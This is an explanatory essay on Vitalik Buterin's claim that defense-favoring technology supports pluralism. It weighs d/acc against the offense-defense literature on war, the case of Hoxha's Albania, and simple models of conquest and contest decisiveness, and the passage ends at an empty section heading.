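# The claim that defensive technology favors pluralism and decentralization

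## The claim and the people who have made it

The claim that defensive technology favors pluralism concerns the political effects of walls, weapons, vaccines and encryption. Its proponents argue that where defending is easier than attacking, small actors stay independent and freer forms of government do better, while where attacking is easier, the strong absorb the weak and power collects in few hands. The offense-defense balance compares the resources an attacker needs to take something with the resources its holder needs to keep it. A technology favors defense if it raises the resources needed to attack relative to those needed to defend. The holder can be a state, a Swiss canton, a village, a firm or one person with a laptop, and "unit" is a convenient word for any actor that can hold its own position.

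Scholars of war argued a version of this claim about states for much of the twentieth century. Vitalik Buterin has done the most to revive it. He is a programmer who at nineteen created Ethereum, the world's second most valuable blockchain (Fortune, 2023). A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly and no single company controls. Buterin's program of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, extends the idea from armies to disease, hacking and misinformation. It is also more ambitious politically, since Buterin is concerned with whether people will be free within states, while the older writers mostly wanted to know how many states there would be.

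### Buterin's versions, from "easier" to "inherent"

Buterin set out the claim in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for faster technological progress driven by markets. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but objected that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead it in the right direction.

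A world that favors defense is better, he writes, because fewer people die and less wealth is wasted. A less appreciated benefit, he argues, is that open government that respects people's freedom has an "easier" time there. He points to the mountains that sheltered Switzerland and the upland peoples of Zomia in Southeast Asia, and to the open Eurasian steppe, which offered no such protection. He thinks the ideal setting makes invasion difficult and voluntary trade easy, so a sealed fortress would not qualify.

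The same essay separately argues that groups without a center are bad at punishing. Buterin had advised Gitcoin Grants, a scheme for funding public goods around Ethereum in which people use small donations to signal which projects deserve support. In its fourth round, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers whom part of the community considered harmful. Buterin thought the problem was that donors could vote for projects but not against them, so for the fifth round he proposed negative contributions, which would let people pay to take money away from a project they disliked. Many people hated the idea, and he concluded that the difficulty of punishing without a center is why even very democratic organizations leave such decisions to a small board.

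He proposes defensive technology as a way to avoid the problem. If computers are secure, nobody has to invade people's privacy to chase hackers. If users have good tools for blocking and spotting scams, they have less reason to fight over censorship, and if vaccines arrive quickly, the authorities have less reason to go after people for spreading a disease. One quarrel over grants is weak evidence about human psychology, but communities do hand punishment over to boards, courts and police, and the argument assumes only that they would hand over less if there were less to punish.

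In a 2024 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Buterin emphasized how danger shapes people's outlook. He said that the mindset on the Mongolian steppe is to conquer or be conquered, and that this fosters dystopian government. Drawing on Sarah Paine's contrast between continental and maritime powers, he said that an island power is more likely to value freedom, trade and foreigners. He advised using technology to give the whole world something like the protection of a mountain range or a river.

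Buterin's host, Rob Wiblin, then restated the idea in a way that changed its meaning. Wiblin suggested that some technologies let a government dominate an area and tax its people ruinously, while others let people defend themselves and so preserve liberalism and diversity. Buterin agreed and added that fewer people would die. But in the Swiss example a country defends itself against a foreign army, whereas in Wiblin's version people defend themselves against their own government, and mountains that help with the first may not help with the second.

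The boldest version came in January 2025, in *d/acc* (2025), which Buterin subtitled "one year later". He now asserts an "inherent tie" between easy defense and dispersed political power: any decentralized, democratic or liberal structure does best when defense is easy and has the hardest time when it is not. He also describes the path by which things go wrong. Where defense is hard, a period of war of all against all is the likely outcome, and eventually the strongest rule. Elsewhere in the essay he gives a quieter variant, in which somebody offers protection to frightened people and then stays at the top permanently. (He excludes feudal castles as a model of good defense.)

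"Inherent" is a stronger claim than "easier." The 2023 wording describes a tendency, so a few well-defended tyrannies would not refute it. An inherent tie should hold wherever defense is easy, or at least come with an explanation of the exceptions. The 2025 passage describes how weak defense leads to a strongman, but not how strong defense would lead to pluralism. Strong defense can close that route to despotism in a society that a despot already governs.

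### What d/acc speeds up, and what it refuses

The "d" in d/acc stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential, the last meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others. As a working definition, d/acc is the program of speeding up defensive technologies that also disperse power.

Buterin divides defensive technologies between the world of atoms and the world of bits. For large-scale physical defense, he prefers resilient infrastructure, such as satellite internet and independent solar power for every village, to missile shields. On a small scale, he wants air filtering, early detection of epidemics and vaccines that local laboratories can make. He divides digital defenses by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. When they agree, as with a thief emptying someone's account, he calls the protection cyber defense. His examples include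 hardened operating systems and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a person prove she is a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen she is. He uses the term info defense for protection against threats such as misinformation, where people don't agree on the attacker. His favorite example is Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction.

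D/acc took its name in response to e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement for speeding up technological progress in general. Buterin has some sympathy for e/acc and thinks, for instance, that American regulators block too many drugs. But he argues in *My techno-optimism* that enthusiasm for military technology in general requires a belief that the dominant power will reliably be one of the good guys, now and in future wars. He doesn't think decentralizing the acceleration solves this problem. In *d/acc* he grants that spreading powerful tools widely may prevent one faction from becoming a global dictatorship, but if the tools favor offense, there is still a danger of catastrophe, and someone could still take power as a protector and keep it permanently.

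He also rejects seeking safety through central control. His general complaint is that too many plans to save the world give a small group extreme and opaque power and hope for the best. He had a recent example in November 2023, when OpenAI's five-member board tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, for reasons it would not explain, and the employees revolted. In 2025 he added that central authorities are often the source of the risk themselves. He says government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, and he notes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus travels through the air. He doesn't want to slow everything down either, because delay does great harm and whoever cheats gets ahead.

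Artificial intelligence strains the program most, as Buterin acknowledges. Safety researchers had objected that defensive technologies take decades, while superintelligent AI might arrive in five years. He replied in the 2025 essay that he would start with legal liability and, if convinced that something stronger was necessary, would want the capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One design would fit industrial AI hardware with chips that stop working unless three international bodies sign off every week. This control would be centralized, even though three bodies would share it. According to *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026), by November 2026 he thought a brake on AI had no prospect of success and was warning that AI safety without a counter-model would end in the supremacy of a few.

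He is equally unsure that dispersed power would last. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, he compared a single controlled AI, which someone could switch off, with what he called polytheistic AI, in which each country, and perhaps each company and person, has its own system. He said the dispersed version is healthier by any normal political theory but might not be stable. Its stability depends on how actors grow. Let P be an actor's power. If every actor grows exponentially at the same rate, so that dP/dt = gP, the ratio between any two of them never changes. If the growth rate rises with size, say dP/dt = kP², the logarithm of the leader's ratio to a rival rises at the rate k(P₁ − P₂), and a small lead becomes a large one. Even when growth rates are equal, constant ratios would preserve any existing concentration of power.

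When asked in the same conversation who disagreed with d/acc, Buterin said he felt that everyone agreed with the idea. The general criticisms he had heard were about who would pay for the defensive technologies and whether they would come in time. Neither criticism addresses whether easy defense helps free government. CoinMarketCap's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Decentralization To Prevent Power Concentration* describes a later essay, "Balance of Power", in which he treats preventing excessive concentration of power as the key to progress without social crisis. The real dispute over the link between defense and political order is in older work by people who studied war.

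### The older claim, about the number and size of states

The political scientist Jack Levy reviewed much of that literature in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984). Many of the hypotheses he collected concern how often wars break out. Others concern the number and size of states, and for these he draws on five authors: Quincy Wright, who published *A Study of War* in 1942; the sociologist Stanislav Andreski, who wrote on how armies shape societies; George Quester, whose *Offense and Defense in the International System* appeared in 1977; Robert Gilpin, who theorized about how great powers rise and decline; and the economic historian Richard Bean.

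They share the idea that conquerors absorb their neighbors when attack has the advantage, leaving a few large states, while small states survive when defense has it. By the same logic, a stronger defense makes a breakaway province hard to retake. Gilpin's version resembles the economics of a firm. A state expands until the cost of the next gain equals its benefit, so anything that raises the cost of conquest stops the expansion sooner. Bean argued that the smallest size at which a state could survive rose in Europe between about 1400 and 1600, when siege artillery and large infantry armies removed the advantage of castles.

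Levy doubted that anybody had defined the balance well enough to test such ideas, but the hypothesis clearly predicts only the number of governments and the area each one rules. A continent with forty despots fits it as well as a continent with forty republics. Andreski also commented on how firmly a government controls the land it already holds, but that is a separate question. Buterin can cite the five scholars who agree on state size as support for the survival of small states, but he needs a further argument for democracy and individual freedom.

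### Three outcomes under one word

"Pluralism" can mean three different outcomes, each of which can occur without the others. Plurality between units means that many independent units exist side by side, whatever each is like inside, which is what the older theorists counted. Plurality within units means that power inside a unit is dispersed and people can replace its rulers. Personal independence means that an individual can live, speak or leave without a ruler's permission.

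Switzerland has a good deal of plurality between political units, plurality within them, and personal independence. This makes it an attractive example, but it cannot show which of the three its mountains produced. The three can also occur separately. Forty walled cities under forty tyrants would have plurality between units but none within them, while a world federation with honest elections would have the reverse. Buterin gives an example of personal independence without either kind of plurality, citing the Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor far away. In a huge despotic empire, distance and the ruler's limited attention left many people practically free. In 2023 he feared that cameras and machine analysis would remove those limits and leave dissidents nowhere to hide.

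The outcomes may also support one another. If there are many independent states and people can move between them, a ruler who treats subjects badly will lose some of them, and may govern more gently to keep the rest. A country that does not fear invasion has less reason to maintain a large army, and a ruler without a large army has less force to use against the population. Besides good defenses, the first effect requires open borders, and the second requires the ruler to actually keep a smaller army once the country is safe.

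Albania under Enver Hoxha is a hard case because it had the defenses but lacked nearly everything else. Hoxha ruled from 1944 until his death in 1985, when the mountainous country, slightly smaller than Belgium, had about three million people. He broke with Yugoslavia in 1948, the Soviet Union in 1961 and China in 1978, losing a patron each time but keeping control of the country. His army built concrete bunkers across the country, which no foreign army ever tested. The most common figure is about 173,000 bunkers, or one for every seventeen inhabitants, though some accounts give several times as many.

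Albania supports the claim when plurality means independence among states. It was a small state that a larger neighbor might have absorbed, but it stayed independent and held to its own policies so stubbornly that it ended up with almost no allies. Within Albania, a single party held all power, Enver Hoxha led it for four decades, and people had almost no personal independence. Hoxha closed the mosques and churches in 1967, the secret police, known as the Sigurimi, watched for dissent, and the law treated fleeing the country as treason.

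The simplest reply for a defender of d/acc is that the bunkers belonged to the state and dispersed no power, so they were never d/acc technology. That is right, but if the outcome depends on who owns the defenses, then freedom comes from dispersing power, and the tie between defense and liberty looks less inherent than Buterin claimed in 2025. Buterin could also point to his condition about trade, which Albania failed badly, since Hoxha's 1976 constitution forbade even foreign credit. That reply also attributes much of the outcome to a condition other than defense.

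A better reply is that Hoxha behaved like a man who thought his country was easy to attack. Albania then had the steppe mentality despite its mountains, and people who felt safe would have tolerated less from their government. This may be partly right, but a government that uses the fear of invasion to justify its rule has no motive to let the fear fade, and decades without an invasion did not soften the regime much while Hoxha lived. It is also unclear how much the bunkers contributed to Albania's security, given the terrain, the rivalry of the great powers and the fact that no Soviet ally bordered Albania after 1948. Albania does show that a state can be small, independent and heavily fortified for decades without becoming freer. But one country cannot refute a claim about a tendency, so the weaker claim of 2023 still stands.

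### The argument in premises

With the outcomes separated, the case for defensive technology needs all of the following:

1. Some technologies raise the cost of attacking relative to the cost of defending, and people can recognize them early enough to speed them up.
2. When conquest costs more than it is worth, small units keep their independence, which sustains plurality between units.
3. When people can protect themselves cheaply, they need a central protector less and give one less power.
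4. Units that are safe from outsiders and do not depend on a strong protector tend to disperse power inside and to leave individuals more independence.
5. The defenses reach citizens and small groups as well as governments, and people can still remove a bad ruler who has good defenses.

If these premises hold, speeding up defense-favoring technology promotes pluralism in every sense of the word. The older theorists mainly address premise 2. Albania is a counterexample to premise 4 if that premise is taken without premise 5.

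The entrenchment objection is that defense-favoring technology preserves the existing distribution of power, however concentrated it is. It protects whoever holds a position when the contest starts, whether a dictator or a canton.

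## What makes a technology favor defense

Premise 1 holds only if people can recognize a defense-favoring technology before anyone has used it on a large scale. Scholars of war have had trouble doing so even in hindsight, partly because they have used at least five definitions of a defensive advantage. The same weapon can favor defense under one definition and offense under another.

### Five definitions

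The most familiar definition is based on land, and the American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard version in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). By his definition, offense has the advantage when a state can defeat an enemy army and take its land more easily than it can defend its own, and defense has the advantage when defending is easier. Quester had used territory as the test a year earlier.

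"Easier" can mean less costly or more likely to succeed. The political scientist James Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), takes it to cover both, but an invasion can be cheap to launch and still likely to fail. Writers also differ over what they compare offense with. Stephen Van Evera, in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), thinks that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he calls a period offense-dominant when conquest is easier than usual. A period can therefore count as offense-dominant even if every attacker still needs a larger army than the defender.

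Other writers classify the weapons themselves, counting mobile, long-range, hard-hitting arms as offensive and mines and fortifications as defensive. In 1932, diplomats at the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva tried to agree on which weapons were offensive, so that governments could ban them. They failed, largely because governments tended to describe the weapons they relied on as defensive. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. Even a fortress can help an aggressor, since a few troops behind walls can hold one frontier while the rest of the army invades across another.

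Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann define the balance as a ratio of costs in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998). If the defender spends X on its forces and the attacker would have to spend Y to take the territory, the balance is Y/X. At a ratio of 3, the attacker must spend three times as much as the defender, so a higher ratio favors defense. This definition suits Buterin's claim best because it applies to bank accounts as easily as to territory.

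A fourth definition concerns the incentive to strike first, meaning whether a state with a given army does better to attack or to wait to be attacked. This incentive is related to how large a force conquest requires, as Van Evera shows with simple figures. Suppose a surprise attack turns a state's two-to-one inferiority into a two-to-one superiority. If conquest takes three times the defender's forces, the surprise achieves little, but if it takes only one and a half times, the surprise can win the war. The incentive to strike first doesn't always match the ease of conquest, though, because the gain from surprise also depends on how exposed the other side's forces are.

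Fearon's own definition uses expected value. Let A be the value a state can expect from attacking a particular rival, and D the value it can expect from defending against an attack by that rival. A change in technology or geography shifts the balance toward offense if it raises A − D and toward defense if it lowers it. A wider sea between two countries, for example, would make attacking less valuable relative to defending. Because the definition describes the effect of a change, it does not require a fixed point at which offense and defense are equal.

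The same weapon can count as offensive or defensive, depending on which of these definitions is used. A nuclear missile is offensive by character because of its range and destructive power. By the territorial test it favors defense, because it can't be used to occupy a province and it makes the country that has it extremely hard to conquer. The cost ratio depends on the attacker's goal. Taking over a nuclear-armed country might cost more than any government could pay, while destroying one of its cities costs much less than reliably protecting it.

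The incentive to strike a nuclear power first depends on where it keeps its weapons. A surprise attack could destroy bombers crowded onto exposed airfields, but missiles on hidden submarines would survive and could be used to retaliate. Fearon therefore concludes that nuclear weapons shift the balance toward defense if governments deploy them well, and toward offense if they don't.

### Levy's verdict and the reply

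Levy found this kind of confusion throughout the literature he reviewed in 1984. He concluded that the offense-defense balance was too vague and broad to be useful in theoretical analysis. He thought some of the separate variables that writers had included in it might be useful, but scholars would first have to define them much more carefully.

A hypothesis can be informative under one definition of offensive or defensive advantage and empty under another. If an offensive advantage means that striking first is advantageous, the claim that it tempts states to strike first adds little. The hypothesis about the number of states has the same weakness. If a defensive advantage just means that small states are hard to conquer, it is almost true by definition that small states survive when defense has the advantage. The hypothesis is informative only if one can identify the advantage without first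 looking at which states survived.

Glaser and Kaufmann replied to such criticism by narrowing the concept. Their ratio concerns two particular states and assumes that both choose the best strategies and forces available to them, so that a commander's mistakes are not attributed to the technology. Analysts need not classify weapons as offensive or defensive, only determine how each weapon changes the ratio. They also argue that the balance can be measured, because military planners already make similar estimates of whether a campaign would succeed.

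I find no reason to doubt that this gives the concept a definite meaning. 

Measuring the balance in advance is harder, because armies often discover the best strategy for a new weapon only by fighting with it.

Van Evera widens the concept of the offense-defense balance to include military doctrine, social structure and alliances, along with technology and geography. His version is a good guide to how safe a country is, since a weak state with a strong ally may be secure. But Fearon objects that it comes close to a tautology, because states that practice "defensive diplomacy" are by definition trying to avoid war. He adds that Van Evera's account of nineteenth-century Europe relies almost entirely on British policy and Bismarck's diplomacy. The narrower concept is the right one for d/acc, which is a program for technology, because a country that owes its safety to an ally is not evidence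 for Buterin's claim about defensive technology.

Fearon proposes judging the offense-defense balance after the fact by looking at how wars between roughly equal opponents went. Long wars of attrition suggest that defense had the advantage, and short wars with decisive battles suggest that offense did. He applies this test to European wars since 1648.

Death counts are a less reliable measure of the balance between offense and defense. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok used long-run rates of death in war to argue that the balance rarely changes. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, points out that deaths could rise whichever side is favored, because strong offense should make wars more frequent and strong defense may make them longer, as in the First World War.

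### Tanks and the balance of forces

An advantage for offense is also easy to confuse with an advantage for one army. The conventional view is that tanks favored offense in the 1930s, though few military leaders outside Germany realized it. Yet analysts of the Cold War commonly held that, even leaving nuclear weapons aside, defense had the advantage on the front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, where tanks dominated the conventional forces.

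Fearon uses this puzzle to distinguish the offense-defense balance from the balance of forces. Germany worked out how to use tanks before its rivals did, which raised its chance of winning a war. This advantage by itself changed only the balance of forces. The offense-defense balance changes only if tanks add more to the value of attacking than to the value of defending.

Suppose that before tanks Germany could expect 20 from attacking France and 40 from defending against a French attack. If tanks raise these values to 60 and 80, Germany becomes much more dangerous, but A − D is still −20, so the offense-defense balance has not changed. If tanks instead raise them to 70 and 50, A − D rises to 20 and the balance shifts toward offense. The German victory over France in 1940 therefore doesn't settle whether tanks shifted the balance toward offense. One would also need to know how well the German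 armored divisions would have done against a French invasion.

Jonathan Shimshoni argued that creative commanders can almost always create an advantage for offense, so technology does not determine the balance between offense and defense. Fearon replies that creative defenders can create advantages too, so one has to compare the best each side can do.

Whether to assume that armies make the best use of a weapon depends on the question being asked. The assumption suits a study of how tanks affect warfare in general, but a prediction about a war in 1940 should use the doctrines that the French and German armies actually had. Glaser and Kaufmann accept only a measure of the offense-defense balance that assumes the best use, while Fearon allows both approaches.

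D/acc also needs both. A technology may favor defense once everyone has learned to use it, but a small state can disappear before then. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* makes this point about conquest in general, arguing that a conquered society gets little comfort from knowing that its conqueror will one day have to defend itself.

Beliefs about the offense-defense balance also matter. Van Evera argues that governments that think conquest is easy behave as if it were, and his case studies suggest that the perceived balance affects the risk of war even more than the real one. Buterin's argument about the conquering mindset of the steppe also concerns what people expect from their neighbors, so a new defense would change that mindset only if people trusted it.

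### Three countries and their ratios

The offense-defense balance is therefore specific to a pair of opponents and to what one wants to take from the other. It is not a global condition like the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, a comparison taken from *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*.

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay in The Course Correct, develops the point in arguing against what its author calls "naive defensive acceleration". The author considers Buterin's program the best-known form of the idea that safety comes from speeding up defensive technology, and sees merit in it, but thinks its supporters overestimate what innovation can do alone. The author imagines three countries: Countryland on open plains, mountainous Nationplace, and Stateground, which has long coasts. The essay's ratios compare the attacker's cost with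 the defender's.

| Attacker | What it wants | Attack cost : defense cost | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countryland | Half of Nationplace | 3:1 | Defense |
| Countryland | All of Nationplace | 1:1 | Neither |
| Countryland | Territory in Stateground | 1:2 | Offense |
| Nationplace | Half of Countryland | 1:6 | Offense |

Nationplace's mountains help it hold half of its territory, but its population is too small to defend all of it. A modest improvement in its defenses might therefore make things worse by leading Countryland to try to take the whole country instead of half. Stateground could also see new stockpiles meant for defense against Countryland as a threat, and arm itself for attack.

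When nobody knows in advance which country will attack, the ratios for an attack by either one matter. The essay multiplies the two ratios between Countryland and Nationplace to get what Glaser and Kaufmann call a compound balance: 3:1 × 1:6 = 3:6, or 1:2. For every unit that Nationplace spends, Countryland must spend three to attack or six to defend, so attack looks like the better option for Countryland even though Nationplace has the advantage in both cases. Nationplace's advantage is also greater when it attacks than when it defends, so the essay concludes that both countries have an incentive to attack.

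The arithmetic supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Let a and b be Countryland's costs of attacking and defending, and m and n the same costs for Nationplace. The compound balance is (a/n) × (m/b), which equals (a/b) × (m/n). If it is below 1, attacking must be cheaper than defending for at least one of the countries, but not necessarily for both. Suppose Nationplace can attack for 1 and defend for 4. The ratios in the table then give Countryland a cost of 12 for attacking and 6 for defending. The compound balance is still 1:2, but defending is cheaper for Countryland, which is in danger because Nationplace has an incentive to attack.

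Countryland then builds walls along its borders. These improve its position against Nationplace from 1:6 to 1:1, and the compound balance between the two rises to 3:1, which favors defense. But Stateground has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon, which it has not used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear by keeping the disease inside Countryland. If the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground falls to 1:50, the geometric mean of the two balances is √(3 × 0.02), or about 1:4, so offense now has the advantage overall even though Countryland built only walls. The author grants that this average is only one way to combine the balances, and that nobody has settled which is best.

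The story is contrived and depends on walls that hardly anyone can cross. The author concedes that the danger might disappear if people kept moving between the two countries, because Stateground would then still have to fear its own weapon. Buterin's ideal, in which invasion is difficult and trade is easy, would keep that movement going, so the example is a stronger objection to a sealed fortress than to d/acc. It does show that one cannot add up defenses without considering how each one affects every opponent.

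### Who counts as the attacker

Outside war, the language of attack and defense fits disease best, because people agree that the virus is the threat. *d/acc* describes an imagined pandemic in 2042, when widespread air filtering has already slowed the spread of infection. About 60 percent of people put on masks when their pocket air testers detect the virus, and stay home when they test positive. That is enough to bring the average number of people each patient infects below one, so the outbreak dies away. A natural virus doesn't plan or spend money, so there are no attacker's costs to calculate. With an engineered virus, the costs of attack and defense matter again, because its maker could look for a strain that the testers miss.

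Computer security also fits fairly well, because one can compare what an owner must spend to protect an account with what an intruder must spend to break into it. But the result still depends on the opponent. Breaking a phone's lock may be a minor expense for an intelligence agency even if it would cost a thief more than the phone is worth.

Buterin separates cyber defense from info defense by whether people agree on who the attacker is, and this agreement varies in the same way. Nearly everyone sides against the thief, but people may disagree about a police officer who wants to open a suspect's phone, even though the phone and its lock are the same. His distinction therefore applies to uses of a technology, and one operating system can provide both kinds of defense.

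With misinformation, people disagree about who is the attacker and who is the defender. If two groups argue over a medical claim, each may see the other as attacking the truth. Swapping the labels turns a ratio of 3:1 into 1:3, so the same tool favors defense according to one group and offense according to the other.

One solution is to define the defender as whoever holds the position at the start. A commenter on *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* reasons this way about a future conflict with hostile AI, in which humans would be the defenders because they are the incumbents. The rule is clear and doesn't require judging who deserves to win. For the same reason, it makes a junta that seized power last year the defender against citizens who want their elections back. In public debate, it makes the prevailing opinion the defender, so a defensive tool would have made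 the World Health Organization's mistake about how Covid spreads harder to correct.

The alternative is to define the attacker as whoever is in the wrong. This gives more attractive verdicts, but then a technology that favors defense is one that favors the right side, and freedom unsurprisingly does better when that side has the advantage. Buterin also refuses to assume that the good guys are in charge, so he can't let the authorities decide who is in the wrong.

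His test of agreement among reasonable people avoids both problems when they do agree. Community Notes extends the test a little further. It requires approval from across the political spectrum, so neither camp can decide alone who counts as the attacker. For the same reason, it helps least in the most bitter disputes, where the camps cannot agree on a correction.

### If no technology is defensive in itself

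In *d/acc*, Buterin says he wants to build tools that are "naturally more effective" for building and protecting than for destroying. If the balance between offense and defense depends on who the opponents are, what they want and how they use a technology, then strictly speaking no tool has this property by nature. The Course Correct draws that conclusion from the older literature on war, and gives the example of missile defense, which can also help an attacker because a country that expects to shoot down its enemy's retaliation has less to fear from striking first.

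A weaker version of Buterin's idea still holds, which is that some technologies help defenders in most of the conflicts where people are likely to use them. A vaccine that any local laboratory can make protects people against almost anyone who might spread the disease. But if one government keeps the vaccine to itself, it can protect its own population and then release the disease on others. Whether the vaccine favors defense therefore depends partly on who has it. Spreading a technology widely can be part of what makes it defensive, and this is a better reason for linking defense to decentralization than Buterin usually offers.

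It is harder to recognize early that a technology will favor defense when its effect depends on how both sides deploy it. Fearon mentions technologies for which the best response to an offensive deployment is another offensive deployment, while the best response to a defensive deployment is a defensive one. Such a technology favors neither offense nor defense by itself. An arms control agreement could help the two sides settle on defensive deployments, but without one, speeding up the technology would not help defense.

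The "inherent tie" between easy defense and free government is the weakest part of the claim, because even if a technology helps defenders in most conflicts, the conflicts that matter most for pluralism may be the exceptions. A technology can have different effects when a large state tries to absorb a small one, when a government tries to silence a citizen, and when citizens try to remove their government. Cheap cameras with face recognition help a shopkeeper protect her stock from thieves, and the same cameras help the police find everyone who attended a protest. Because thefts are much more common than protests, a count of successful defenses might show a large gain from the cameras even in a town where people had become afraid to protest.

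## How costly conquest keeps small units independent

The case for premise 2, that small units stay independent when conquest costs more than it is worth, begins with simple arithmetic. Give every unit a strength, which can stand for soldiers, money or anything else it can put into a fight. The defender's multiplier is the number by which a unit's strength is multiplied when someone attacks it, so at a multiplier of 3 one defender holds off three attackers. A unit of strength d survives an attacker of strength a if

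k × d ≥ a,

where k is the multiplier. This is close to Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio, except that a single multiplier applies to every pair of units.

Suppose at first that units don't form alliances, that any unit able to conquer a neighbor does so, and that the conqueror gains all of the neighbor's strength. All three assumptions are unrealistic, and relaxing them changes the result in different directions.

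### Five units and one multiplier

For example, five units might have strengths of 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5, multiplied when they defend. At a multiplier of 1, the largest can beat each of the others and ends with all 100. At a multiplier of 3, the two smallest defend with 15 and 30, so the largest absorbs both and reaches 55. It then stops, because the remaining two defend with 60 and 75. At a multiplier of 8, even the smallest defends with 40, just enough to hold off the largest, and all five survive.

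If the largest unit does all the conquering and starts with the weakest neighbor, the full set of outcomes is as follows.

| Multiplier | Units left | Strengths at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.75 | 1 | 100 |
| 2.75 to just under 4.5 | 3 | 55, 25, 20 |
| 4.5 to just under 8 | 4 | 45, 25, 20, 10 |
| 8 or more | 5 | 40, 25, 20, 10, 5 |

No value of the multiplier leaves exactly two units. Just below 2.75, the largest unit can conquer the unit of 20. The conquest raises the largest unit's strength to 75, which is enough to take the unit of 25 as well. A small decline in the multiplier can therefore turn three independent units into one empire. The outcome also depends on the order of conquest. At a multiplier of 2.7, if the unit of 25 takes the smallest one first, the largest can reach only 50, and three units survive.

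Survival depends as much on the starting inequality as on the multiplier. Five units of 20 would all survive at a multiplier of 1, with no defensive advantage at all. Five units of 80, 8, 6, 4 and 2 have the same total strength, but the largest would absorb all the others at a multiplier of 8. For everyone to be safe from the start, the multiplier must be at least the strength of the strongest unit divided by that of the weakest, which is 8 in the first example and 40 in the last. Better defensive technology can raise the multiplier while the leading power grows faster still, and the small units will then be in more danger than before. (The multiplier also protects the unit of 55 from its two remaining neighbors, which matters for the entrenchment objection.)

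### What the conqueror gains

The sudden collapse below 2.75 depends on conquered units adding their full strength to the conqueror's. They might add only half, because some of their people flee or resist and the conqueror has to leave garrisons behind. At a multiplier of 2.7, the largest unit would then grow from 40 to 47.5 by taking the two smallest and stop there, because the unit of 20 can defend with a strength of 54.

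The economist Ronald Findlay, in *Towards A Model of Territorial Expansion and the Limits of Empire*, also asks whether conquest is worthwhile. In his model, a people divides its labor between farming and fighting. More soldiers win more land, but each additional soldier extends the frontier by less than the last and leaves one person fewer to farm. The empire reaches its best size when one more soldier would add as much to output as one more farmer. If the neighbors become better at fighting, each soldier wins less land and the best size shrinks. Findlay's model supports Gilpin's account of why states stop expanding.

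Findlay then assumes that the empire absorbs the people it conquers, which makes expansion more attractive. In his model, if the returns to enlarging the army rise at first and fall only after it passes a certain size, an empire can have two stable sizes, one small and one large. It may stay small for centuries because modest expansion brings no net gain, until an exceptional leader pushes it past the threshold and each conquest makes the next worthwhile. Findlay's examples include the Mongols under Genghis Khan.

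Whether conquest is worthwhile also depends on what people produce. Findlay finds that when manufactured goods that need no land become more valuable, a state can gain by moving soldiers into workshops and giving up territory. The exception is when conquest brings in workers, as when Burmese kings attacked Thailand to carry off skilled craftsmen. A small unit can therefore stay independent because it has little that a conqueror wants, even if its defenses are poor.

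### How decisive fighting is

Under the survival rule, an attacker with slightly more than k × d always wins and one with slightly less always loses. Real contests are less certain. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied what happens when greater fighting effort gives a larger or smaller advantage. He defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples include states, Chicago gangs under Prohibition, and gold miners facing claim jumpers. Each participant chooses how much to produce and how much to fight.

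A contest function gives each side's share of the prize, or its chance of winning, from the effort both sides make. In the standard form, if two rivals put in efforts x and y, the first gets

xᵍ / (xᵍ + yᵍ).

The exponent g is the decisiveness parameter. When g is low, doubling one's effort gains little, but when it is high, a small advantage in effort wins nearly everything.

Suppose two rivals always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and each year's contest redistributes all the resources. The ratio between them next year is this year's ratio raised to the power g, which measures how decisive the fighting is. With g = 0.5, a lead of 4 to 1 shrinks to 2 to 1 and then to about 1.4 to 1. With g = 2, a lead of 1.5 to 1 grows to 2.25, then 5.1, then more than 25. In this simple version, the rivals persist only if g is below 1. Under Hirshleifer's general condition, anarchy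 lasts only when decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive.

If either condition fails, Hirshleifer sees two possible results. One is hierarchy, which resembles Buterin's account of war leading to rule by the strongest. The other is what he calls amorphy, in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them. Fish in the open sea live this way, eating what they find without guarding a territory. So when defense is very hard, there can be no ownership at all, a possibility Buterin leaves out of his warning about a strongman.

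Decisiveness is different from defensive advantage. The multiplier determines how much stronger an attacker must be to have an even chance, while decisiveness determines how quickly the odds change on either side of that point. To combine them, one can put the defender's multiplied strength into the contest function, so that its chance of holding out is (kd)ᵍ / ((kd)ᵍ + aᵍ). When the unit of 5 faces the unit of 40, its chances are:

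| Multiplier | Chance if g = 1 | Chance if g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 6% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 67% | 94% |

The smallest unit, which was safe at a multiplier of 8 under the simple rule, now has only an even chance. Doubling the multiplier helps it much more when fighting is decisive. Low decisiveness helps the weaker side, even when that side is attacking, and can let rivals survive without any defensive advantage.

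But low decisiveness keeps a small unit alive only if it can survive a defeat. In Hirshleifer's model of anarchy, a rival that does badly one year may still have some resources to recover with. If one defeat means annexation, a unit with a 67 percent chance of surviving each attack has only about a 30 percent chance of surviving three. A defensive technology that makes outcomes less certain might therefore prolong a rivalry over trade or border districts without protecting a small country from conquest.

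### Costs that don't shrink with the unit

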